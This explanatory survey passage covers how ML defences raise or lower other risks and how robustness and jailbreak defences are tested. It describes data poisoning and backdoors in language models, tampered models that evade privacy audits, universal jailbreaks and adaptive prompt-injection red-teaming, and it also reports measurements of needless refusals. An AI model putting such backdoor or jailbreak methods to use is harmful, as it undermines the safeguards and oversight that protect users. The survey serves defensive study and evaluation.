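Encrypting a model's memory or padding its answers doesn't change its weights, but most other defences do. Changing the weights can raise or lower the model's exposure to attacks the defence wasn't designed to stop. For example, if the clinic's developer retrains the scan reader to resist altered scans, a curious customer may find it easier to tell whose scans were in the training data.

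Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed how a defence against one risk can affect other risks, and they call these side effects unintended interactions. They conjecture that a model's overfitting and memorisation underlie them.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. It is the amount by which including record $i$ in the training set $S$ raises the chance that the trained model labels that record correctly:

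$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_S(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

Suppose models trained on an unusual scan label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it only 30% of the time. The difference is 65 percentage points, so the models trained on the scan have largely memorised it. The membership attack LiRA also compares models trained with and without a record, which is why memorised records are easy targets.

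More training data reduces overfitting, because a new input is more likely to resemble one that the model has seen. A model with more parameters can fit more individual records. It tends to memorise rare records, such as scans of an unusual disease, because there are few similar ones to learn from. Memorised records also tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, so an attacker can alter them less and still push them across it.

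To predict how a defence will change another risk, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that the defence and the risk have in common. If a factor increases as the defence gets more effective, and the risk increases with that factor, they expect the defence to raise the risk. If one of these relationships is positive and the other negative, they expect the defence to lower the risk.

Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors in their tables. Model capacity and the difference in the model's behaviour between training records and other records point to a higher risk. Data size, rare records, distance to the boundary and reliance on stable features point to a lower one. A majority vote would therefore wrongly predict a lower risk. The procedure gives the right answer because it lets an expert decide which factor dominates, but an expert who already knows the answer can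 easily choose the factor that produces it.

Duddu and colleagues found that their procedure agreed with most published results, but they had built the tables from much the same literature. Their two new predictions are better evidence. They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make its inputs harder to reconstruct, but only when each record had few attributes. On census data, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with ten attributes and barely changed with 20 or 30. They also correctly predicted that publishing explanations of a model's answers would leak the make-up of its training set. Both tests used small models, and the team chose these tests because it already had the code.

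Later results on membership inference mostly fit the conjecture. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), removing a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 classifier also cut the accuracy of membership inference from 61.8% to 56.9%, probably because the model overfitted less. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is less effective against models trained to avoid overfitting. Many older results come from heavily overfitted classifiers, so they may exaggerate the risk of membership inference.

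The procedure can't determine how adversarial training affects model copying or how differential privacy affects poisoning, because in each case the defence and the risk share too few factors. Duddu and colleagues also stress that their framework shows correlation, not causation.

### Robustness at the expense of privacy

The best-documented side effect is that training a model on attacked inputs (adversarial training) makes membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences on small image classifiers. Three were forms of adversarial training, three came with proofs of robustness, and all six raised the risk. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. As in the membership game, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

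| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, new images | Best membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| PGD | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 90.10% | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| TRADES | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

The model trained with PGD is robust on 96% of its training images but on only 47% of new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap directly by altering an image and guessing "member" if the model still labels it correctly. That guess is right for 96.08% of members and 53.39% of non-members, or

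$$\frac{96.08 + 53.39}{2} \approx 74.7\%$$

of the time, which is nearly as good as the best attack in the table. The model has overfitted in its robustness much more than in its ordinary accuracy.

Models with similar robustness can leak different amounts of information about their training data. TRADES gave almost the same robust accuracy on new images as PGD, but the best membership attack was right 67% of the time against TRADES and 76% against PGD. A developer who compared only robust accuracy would see no reason to prefer TRADES.

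These average accuracies are a poor guide to how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms. Song and colleagues also trained their classifiers on at most 60,000 images, so their results can't establish whether today's most robust classifiers, which train on millions of generated images, leak less. They may, because more data should narrow the gap.

### Are robust models easier to copy?

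Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, copied image classifiers by querying them with unrelated pictures and training a new model on the answers. Their results for photographs of house numbers show the copy's accuracy:

| Queries | Copy of an ordinary model | Best copy of an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.17% | 65.39% |
| 25,000 | 71.65% | 78.12% |
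| 50,000 | 84.29% | 86.76% |

The advantage shrinks as the attacker sends more queries. The right-hand column shows only the best of eight robust models for each row, which exaggerates the effect. Still, all eight were easier to copy than the ordinary model at the two smaller query counts. The copies also had some of the original's robustness.

This result calls for caution. Khaled and colleagues added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data and retrained, whereas standard adversarial training computes new attacks as the model changes. Their robust models lost no accuracy on ordinary images, which is unusual.

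Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) got a more complicated result with *AMULET*, a software library for testing the side effects of defences. As they strengthened adversarial training, stolen copies of a model agreed with the original more often, but partly because the original had become worse. On one set of face photographs, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 84% to 66%. On census data, stronger training made little difference.

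In ownership disputes, adversarial training makes some false accusations of copying harder to make but weakens some honest owners' fingerprints, because both rely on adversarial examples.

### Differential privacy against poison and altered inputs

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a model, so it should also limit a poisoner who controls only a few records. Waheed and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it on 67,349 short texts to tell positive from negative opinions, and some of those texts contained a backdoor. The table shows how often the backdoor's trigger worked at different values of ε, the privacy parameter. A lower ε means stronger privacy.

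| Poisoned records | No defence | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The defence worked almost perfectly against 67 poisoned records but had no effect against 3,367, so testing only one of these counts would have led to a wrong conclusion about the other. Private training lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

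Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by the way the privacy guarantee weakens for groups. If an attacker controls $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This explains the direction of the result but not the numbers. Suppose the trigger works 2% of the time on a clean model. Leaving aside the small $\delta$ term, the guarantee no longer rules out complete success once

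$$0.02 \times e^{k\varepsilon} \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge \frac{3.9}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 that takes four records, and at ε = 8 it takes one. The measured protection lasted to at least 67 records, so most of it is unproven. It probably comes from the training steps that shrink large gradients and add noise. One earlier analysis that the paper cites attributes all of it to the shrinking.

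ONION, a filter designed to stop backdoor attacks, did better when there were many poisoned examples. It deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context. It held the attack success rate to about 8% however many poisoned examples were used, and it lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. But the trigger was a rare string, which is the easiest kind to detect, and an ordinary phrase would be harder to catch.

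Earlier studies of simpler models disagree about whether differential privacy helps against poisoning, and some found private models more vulnerable than non-private ones. The result on Llama doesn't overturn them because it covers only one task and one kind of backdoor.

Differential privacy is more often a problem for robustness to altered inputs. Duddu and colleagues report that private training tends to leave training records closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change can flip the label. Private training can also make a model look robust when it isn't, because attacks that rely on useful gradients fail while other attacks still work. One study, however, found settings that gave both privacy and robustness. The mathematics of differential privacy can also certify that a prediction is robust when noise is added to an image's pixels rather than during training, but this doesn't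 protect the training data.

### Watermarks and outliers

Because most ownership watermarks are backdoors, the owner needs a model that can learn backdoors. A buyer who removes hidden triggers from a model for honest reasons may also erase the watermark. Differentially private training conflicts with watermarking too, because it suppresses the influence of small, unusual groups of examples, such as the 20 secret scans the clinic's developer might use to mark its model.

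Removing outliers from the training data protects against some poisoning, since poisoned records often look unusual. But if a developer removes the records that a model has memorised most and then retrains, the new model memorises others. For example, in a medical model, patients whose scans were fairly safe before may become the easiest to identify. In contrast, Waheed and colleagues found that removing records of low value to the model did not affect how closely an attacker could copy it, even as the model's accuracy fell.

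### Poison that exposes other people's records

Attackers can use one kind of attack to strengthen another. For example, the hospital that sells scans to the clinic's developer could also become a customer and use the scans it sold to learn about other hospitals' patients.

*Truth Serum* (2022) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who added eight poisoned images to the training set could detect a chosen image's membership 59% of the time, compared with 7% without the poison. Poisoning had the largest effect on the records that had been safest. Attackers can also use poisoning to learn facts about the whole dataset. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), attackers used only the model's predicted labels to learn how common a chosen property was among other people's records, even when the property was unrelated to the model's task.

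The publisher of a pre-trained model can also tamper with it so that it leaks more of the data its users later fine-tune it on. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) used this attack to make language models, and models that link images with text, leak much more of that data.

A privacy audit may not reveal that a model has been tampered with. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes manipulated models for which the person who tampered with them could identify over 99% of the training records on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the usual audits, the accuracy and apparent leakage of these models differed from those of normal models by less than 1% on average. The audits measured only what an attacker who had not tampered with the model could learn.

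Differential privacy puts the same limit on membership inference whether or not the training data is poisoned, because its guarantee holds for every possible set of other records. The guarantee also holds whatever weights the fine-tuning starts from. But it requires the developer to run the private training honestly, and it doesn't cover facts about the dataset as a whole.

Poisoned training data can also mislead people who use membership tests for legitimate purposes, such as a publisher who wants to know whether a developer trained on its books. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of language models so that several such tests performed much worse than chance. They could make a test flag a text that the developer had never used or miss one that it had, and substituting a single document was enough to hide a text. Counting paraphrases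 as members didn't fix the problem, because anything in the training data that changes the model's loss on a passage can affect the test result, whether or not people would consider it a match in wording or meaning.

Membership tests have a proven trade-off between accuracy on clean data and resistance to poisoning. This weakens them as evidence in court, especially when the plaintiff could have posted text that the developer later collected.

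### Secrecy against inspection

Defences that keep training data private can also make poisoning harder to detect. In federated learning, a server that sees each client's update can discard unusual ones, but it can't do this if cryptography lets it see only the sum of the updates.

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 for a single model weight. The average is 10. A server that receives each update separately can use the median, 2, instead, which gives the last hospital little influence. A server that receives only the total, 50, can't distinguish this case from one in which every hospital sent 10.

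Other ways of training on hidden data have the same weakness. Cryptography can make sure that each hospital follows the agreed steps and that nobody sees anyone else's scans, but it doesn't check whether the scans are genuine. The attacks in *Truth Serum* work for a participant who follows the protocol but chooses harmful data. Oualha also lists poisoning among the attacks that federated learning remains vulnerable to.

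Two methods could partly resolve the conflict. Each hospital could prove that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update, or a shielded processor could inspect all the updates and release only the total. Either method would stop the update of 42. But someone has to write the rule for rejecting updates in advance, and investigating an unexpected kind of poison usually requires looking at the data, which the hospitals wanted to prevent.

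### Side effects in language models

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from small classifiers. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 language models with defences against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks. In 128 of 166 comparisons, or 77.1%, they found a statistically significant change in a risk that the defence wasn't meant to affect. The risk went up in 83 of those cases and down in 45.

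It is hard to predict whether a defence will raise or lower another risk. One method for unlearning private data raised compliance with harmful requests by 35.2% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, relative to the undefended model. The same method lowered compliance by 12.4% in a larger Llama model and by 15.5% in one of Google's Gemma models. Ordinary fine-tuning of the small Llama model lowered compliance by 5.8%, so the increase wasn't just due to further training.

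Simple tests can miss the privacy risks that a defence adds. After unlearning harmful content, a Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information just as before, but the success of an attack that extracts e-mail addresses from its training data rose by 60.1%.

Meng and colleagues generated the answers five times for each model, but they didn't train each defended model five times. Their significance test therefore shows that two particular models behave differently, and a second training run with the same defence might have given another result.

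They also propose a cause outside the framework of overfitting and memorisation. Some neurons seem to affect two risks in opposite ways, so a defence that adjusts them to reduce one risk makes the other worse. In five cases, they kept these neurons' weights fixed while training the defence, which offset 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase. A figure above 100% means that the risk ended up lower than before the defence.

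### Which defences help or harm

The grid below collects these results. "LM" marks a result from a language model since 2025, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed here tested the pair.

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Copying | Membership inference | Extraction or reconstruction | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | helps | mixed | mixed | harms | harms | untested |
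| Outlier removal | helps | helps | no effect found | harms | untested | untested |
| Removing backdoors by fine-tuning | untested | helps | untested | helps | untested | untested |
| Differential privacy | mixed | mixed (LM) | untested | helps | helps (LM) | harms (LM) |
| Backdoor watermarks | untested | harms | helps | untested | untested | untested |
| Hiding updates in federated learning | untested | harms | untested | mixed | helps | untested |
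| Training on safety preferences | untested | untested | untested | untested | helps (LM) | helps (LM) |
| Unlearning harmful content | untested | untested | untested | untested | harms (LM) | helps (LM) |
| Unlearning private data | untested | untested | untested | untested | helps (LM) | mixed (LM) |

Most of the unmarked cells are based on results from small image classifiers, with some from census tables. The row on hidden updates is based mainly on what the server can see. Watermarks are marked "harms" because they need a model that is open to backdoors. The "harms" entry for differential privacy under misuse comes from a single model, which complied with harmful requests 16.9% more often than its undefended version.

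Even an effect marked in the table may not hold for a different attack of the same kind. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another.

None of the membership inference results in the table come from a language model. One reason is probably the compute required. The strongest membership attacks need many reference models, and a proper test of a defence's side effect would require training one set of them with the defence and another without it.

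## How defences are tested and why results are hard to compare

Tests of robustness easily go wrong. To claim that a model is robust is to claim that no permitted attack works, and trying a few attacks can't establish that. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one deliberately instead of sampling at random.

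### What a fixed list of attacks can show

Suppose that the clinic's developer collects 500 altered scans that fooled earlier models, adds a defence, and finds that the new model reads all of them correctly. Somebody made those scans to fool other models, and an attacker who knew about the defence would make new ones. In the notation used earlier for threat models, if $L$ is the list and $\mathcal{A}$ is everything the attacker may do, then

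$$\max_{a \in L} D(a) \le \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} D(a)$$

and the right-hand side can be much larger than the left.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can still show that a defence is bad. When NIST tested DeepSeek's older R1-0528 model with one common jailbreaking technique, the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The 94% rate is poor regardless of how R1-0528 would handle other attacks, but the 8% rate is only weak evidence of how the American models would handle an attack designed for them.

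Some defences stop a standard attack without removing any adversarial examples. If a defence rounds off numbers inside the model, most tiny changes to a pixel have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and attacks that rely on it fail. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate a useful gradient in other ways, for example from the model's answers to many queries.

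Carlini and colleagues want every defence tested with adaptive attacks, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. They consider a test without such attacks "of very limited utility".

### The record of image defences

Many image defences looked strong until somebody attacked them adaptively. Defensive distillation, published in 2016, seemed to cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner soon attacked it with a 100% success rate, and in 2017 they got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Athalye examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two, including adversarial training, withstood their attacks.

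In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The four researchers chose these defences as teaching examples, so the count isn't a failure rate. The 2018 count comes closer to a failure rate because it covered the defences at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof.

A small group of researchers produced most of this record, and some of them also wrote the critiques of language-model testing described below. This matters less than it would if the results depended on interpretation, because anyone with the defended model can check whether it misclassifies an altered image.

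### Rules for a sound test

The 2019 guide turns these failures into rules. The main ones are:

- State the threat model precisely enough that an experiment could refute the claim. Attackers must then stay within it. If a developer claims robustness only to small $\ell_2$ changes, a rotated image does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence is of little use.
- Attack the whole defence, with attacks designed for it, and don't rely on the attack that the model saw in training.
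- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- Publish the code and the trained model. The researchers who examined the 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

Testers should also check their attacks, because a faulty attack can produce the same low success rate as a good defence. A larger perturbation budget should raise the attack's success rate, and a large enough budget should bring it to 100%. Multi-step attacks should succeed more often than single-step attacks, and white-box attacks more often than black-box attacks. Doubling the number of steps should not change the success rate; if it does, the original attack was stopped too early.

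The guide also recommends scoring several attacks image by image. Let $c(a(x))$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The right measure is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, \min_{a}\, c(a(x)) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \min_{a}\, \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, c(a(x))$$

Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Scoring each attack separately gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The correct figure is 0%, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

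Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly. They expect some useless defences would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all.

### The same mistake with language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent language-model defences. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not try to measure the resources an attack would need. They also kept each defence's original test where they could, so the 12 success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

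The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST likewise concluded from its first experiments on hijacked agents that evaluations need to be adaptive. Its test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was partly adaptive. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and selected the most successful one for each combination of model, attacker's task and route into the agent. It then measured the selected attack's success on a different set of scenarios, because the attack may have done best on the first set partly by luck. A real attacker could also write new attacks, which this test did not include.

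OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results against both known and new attacks. On known prompt injections against connections to outside data, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red, a model it trains to find new attacks. According to TechRepublic, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content. The two tests used different scenarios, so a better attacker doesn't fully explain the fall from a perfect score. Still, the known attacks could no longer distinguish GPT-5.5 from Sol, since both models scored 1.000.

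### Six research areas

Rando and colleagues think that better testing alone won't fix this. They argue that the problems themselves have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate since the field moved to language models. They mark seven difficulties across six research areas:

| Area | Defining success | Limiting the attacker | Separating data points | Finding strong attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
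|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Models that resist harmful fine-tuning | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Poisoning and backdoors | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt injection | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Membership inference | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Unlearning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

A harmful output doesn't always mean a jailbreak has succeeded. A user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Prompt injection often has a clearer goal, such as making an agent send an e-mail, but a realistic test needs a working environment with tools and data, which takes a lot of work to build.

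In research on models that resist fine-tuning, the attacker can change the weights as well as the prompt. This threat model isn't useful for an image classifier, because an attacker who can retrain the classifier can simply ruin it. A jailbreaker can accept damage to the model, but only if it still gives the wanted answer. The tester also has to search over the weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

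All seven difficulties apply to poisoning. An attacker can plant almost any behaviour, later training may overwrite it, and a proper experiment compares the poisoned model with a clean one trained from scratch. For models as large as the leading ones, a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

The vague topics and mismatched comparison groups described earlier are problems for unlearning and membership inference. Membership inference has the fewest marks and is the area where differential privacy offers a proven defence.

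The column on finding strong attacks may already be out of date. Rando and colleagues point out that automated attacks on images easily outperform those devised by people, while human experts still found the best attacks on language models. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, even against the best-defended systems. The technique exposes weaknesses in those systems, but it also makes worst-case testing easier.

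### Models as judges

Researchers use language models as judges because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. People who aren't experts also struggle to judge some replies. For example, they can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

Small errors by the judge can swamp the quantity that researchers want to measure. If the true success rate is $s$, and the judge flags a share $h$ of harmful replies and a share $m$ of harmless ones, the reported rate is

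$$s\,h + (1-s)\,m$$

If 2% of attacks truly succeed ($s$), and the judge detects 90% of those successes ($h$) but wrongly flags 5% of failures ($m$), the reported success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of those successes are mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. Even if a model never did anything harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would declare about 63% of scenarios broken after 100 independent attempts at each. OpenAI warns that scores in its GPT-5.6 jailbreak test become less stable at high attack budgets because both the model and the grader have to withstand every attempt.

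The judge can also make a defence look more effective than it is. If a developer adds an output filter that works exactly like the judge, the filter blocks everything the judge would flag. The measured attack success rate is then zero, however many harmful replies both miss.

It helps to check results by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did with their successful attacks. AISI has published a statistical method for measuring how reliable a model judge is. Checks by ordinary code, as in AgentDojo, work only where code can detect the harm.

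### Systems that change without notice

A researcher who tests a commercial model usually can't see which version is running or which filters surround it. Companies update both without saying so. If an attack works in March and fails in May, the cause may be a better model, a new filter or a rule that blocks only that attack.

Even results from the same company can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card compares the new models with recent snapshots of older ones, whose scores may differ from those in earlier cards. OpenAI also tells readers not to compare the card's content-safety scores with older scores that aren't in its tables, because policies, graders and test data have changed.

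Official evaluations can also become outdated when developers change their systems. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The updates may well have made users safer, but the published result applies only to the earlier version.

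### The case that things are improving

Rando and colleagues respond to several opposing views, including the view that progress is harder to measure because the field now studies real problems. On this view, researchers studied tiny pixel changes because the problem was manageable, though hardly any real attacker is limited to such changes, while someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack is a real attacker. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating such attacks is valuable even without a precise definition of harm, but they argue that a field that can't solve small, formal problems has little hope of solving large, vague ones.

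That last step is doubtful, because the clinic can limit the damage from a malicious letter without first solving the problem of small pixel changes. It can allow the model that reads the letter to do nothing except fill in a form.

Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassifications, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never apply that label to a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never write.

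The practical case for layered systems is stronger. OpenAI argues that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak works independently with probability $p$, all $k$ turns succeed with probability $p^k$, which is about 0.5% for $p = 0.9$ and $k = 50$. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker can reuse it at every turn. OpenAI and outside testers therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

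OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak and blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the same jailbreak, it solved 10.0% under the first version of the full safeguards and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is good evidence that layered safeguards help, but the drop to zero is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already seen that attack when it strengthened the safeguards.

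Rando and colleagues object that outsiders can't rigorously test defences that are complicated and secret. OpenAI partly met this objection by showing selected testers its monitor's reasoning and its classifiers' decisions in real time, which real attackers wouldn't see. Other researchers still can't repeat those tests.

### What evaluators found over time

The best evidence that newer models are harder to attack comes from testers who measured how much effort attacks took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart, and the table also includes later results.

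| System | Kind of misuse | AISI's time to develop a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second system, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

Only the first two rows can be compared fairly. They show a fortyfold increase in effort, although the tester could use a publicly known weakness against the first system. The later rows concern a different kind of misuse, and the testers had inside information for GPT-5.6.

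AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Before launch, OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one kind of attack took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break.

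In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably more robust. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it itself, using its own test set.

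Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see hardly any improvement in worst-case security. Both claims fit the evidence. The claim in their title that the field "is not making any progress" is too strong if making an attack take forty times as much work counts as progress. Seven hours of expert work would deter most casual attackers, though not a criminal group or a government. And once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers need only minutes to use it, until the company blocks it.

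### What counts as evidence

Evidence that a defence works varies in how much it covers. A mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions. A certificate for an image classifier is narrower, because it covers only the images for which it was computed. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where a proof also covers future messages. An adaptive test covers the attacks that capable people could devise in the time they had, and a benchmark covers the attacks it includes.

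A field record shows what real attackers did, including things no researcher would have tested, but it contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. In the table, "–" means that the research discussed so far contains nothing substantial.

| Area | Proof or certificate | Adaptive test or benchmark | Field record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Certificates for small changes | AutoAttack and adaptive attacks | – |
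| Poisoning | Voting certificates for small classifiers | Models trained on known amounts of poison | Tay, Gmail's filter, VirusTotal |
| Training-data privacy | Differential privacy | Attacks with reference models | – |
| Prompt injection | Limits on actions, if the software is correct | Simulated agents | – |
| Jailbreaks | – | Expert testing, measured in hours or money | Reported criminal use |
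| Protected hardware | Proofs for encrypted computation, but not for TEEs | Laboratory attacks on chips | – |

The entry on criminal use comes from an opinion article in AI Frontiers, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. One such case shows that the threat is real, but not how common it is.

Proofs are scarce partly because they are expensive. Industries such as avionics formally verify software mainly where regulation requires it, according to NIST, and nobody has yet extended these methods to today's large models at an acceptable cost.

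### Why scores don't add up to a ranking

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

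AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI simulated a low-effort attacker who recombines known techniques, while AISI used experts who could see the defences. AISI's result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was less secure than Grok 4.5, though readers could conclude this if both results appeared in one table. FAR.AI's four figures can be compared with one another, but only for attackers who use tools like FAR.AI's.

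Results from different threat models are comparable only if one attacker can do everything the other can, and most pairs of threat models don't meet this condition. For example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 each allow changes that the other does not.

The way of counting matters as well. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts, while Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance, the rate within 15 attempts would be

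$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{15} \approx 44\%$$

If the same few scenarios failed every time, it would stay at 3.77%. The true rate could be anywhere in between. The attackers and scenarios also differed, so these figures can't show which model is safer.

### Measuring several properties at once

NIST calls results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. It asks researchers to measure several properties of a new defence together, since improving one may worsen another, as happens with adversarial training. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors measure the other properties before and after applying the defence, and state how any change affects the conclusion.

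NIST recommends plotting the results and looking for the Pareto front, the set of defences that no other defence beats on one property without losing on another. Among the four CIFAR-10 models in the earlier table, the models by Amini and colleagues (93.6% clean accuracy, 75.28% robust accuracy) and Wu and colleagues (95.76% and 74.97%) are on the front. Wu's model beats the remaining two on both measures. A leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy alone would put Amini's model first, but a user who expects few attacks would do better with Wu's.

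The same method applies to refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (94.3% against 95.8%) but avoided needless refusals of harmless requests more often (98.9% against 91.7%). Neither model is better on both measures, but OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improves on Sol in both.

The more properties a test measures, the less likely one defence is to win on all of them. If two defences were equally likely to come out ahead on each of $d$ independent properties, the probability that one would beat the other on every property is $2^{1-d}$, which is one half for two properties and about 3% for six. NIST acknowledges that its approach makes testing more expensive and comparisons harder. A single score makes comparison easier only by leaving out the other properties, and the clinic would still have to decide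 how much accuracy or patient privacy to give up for robustness.
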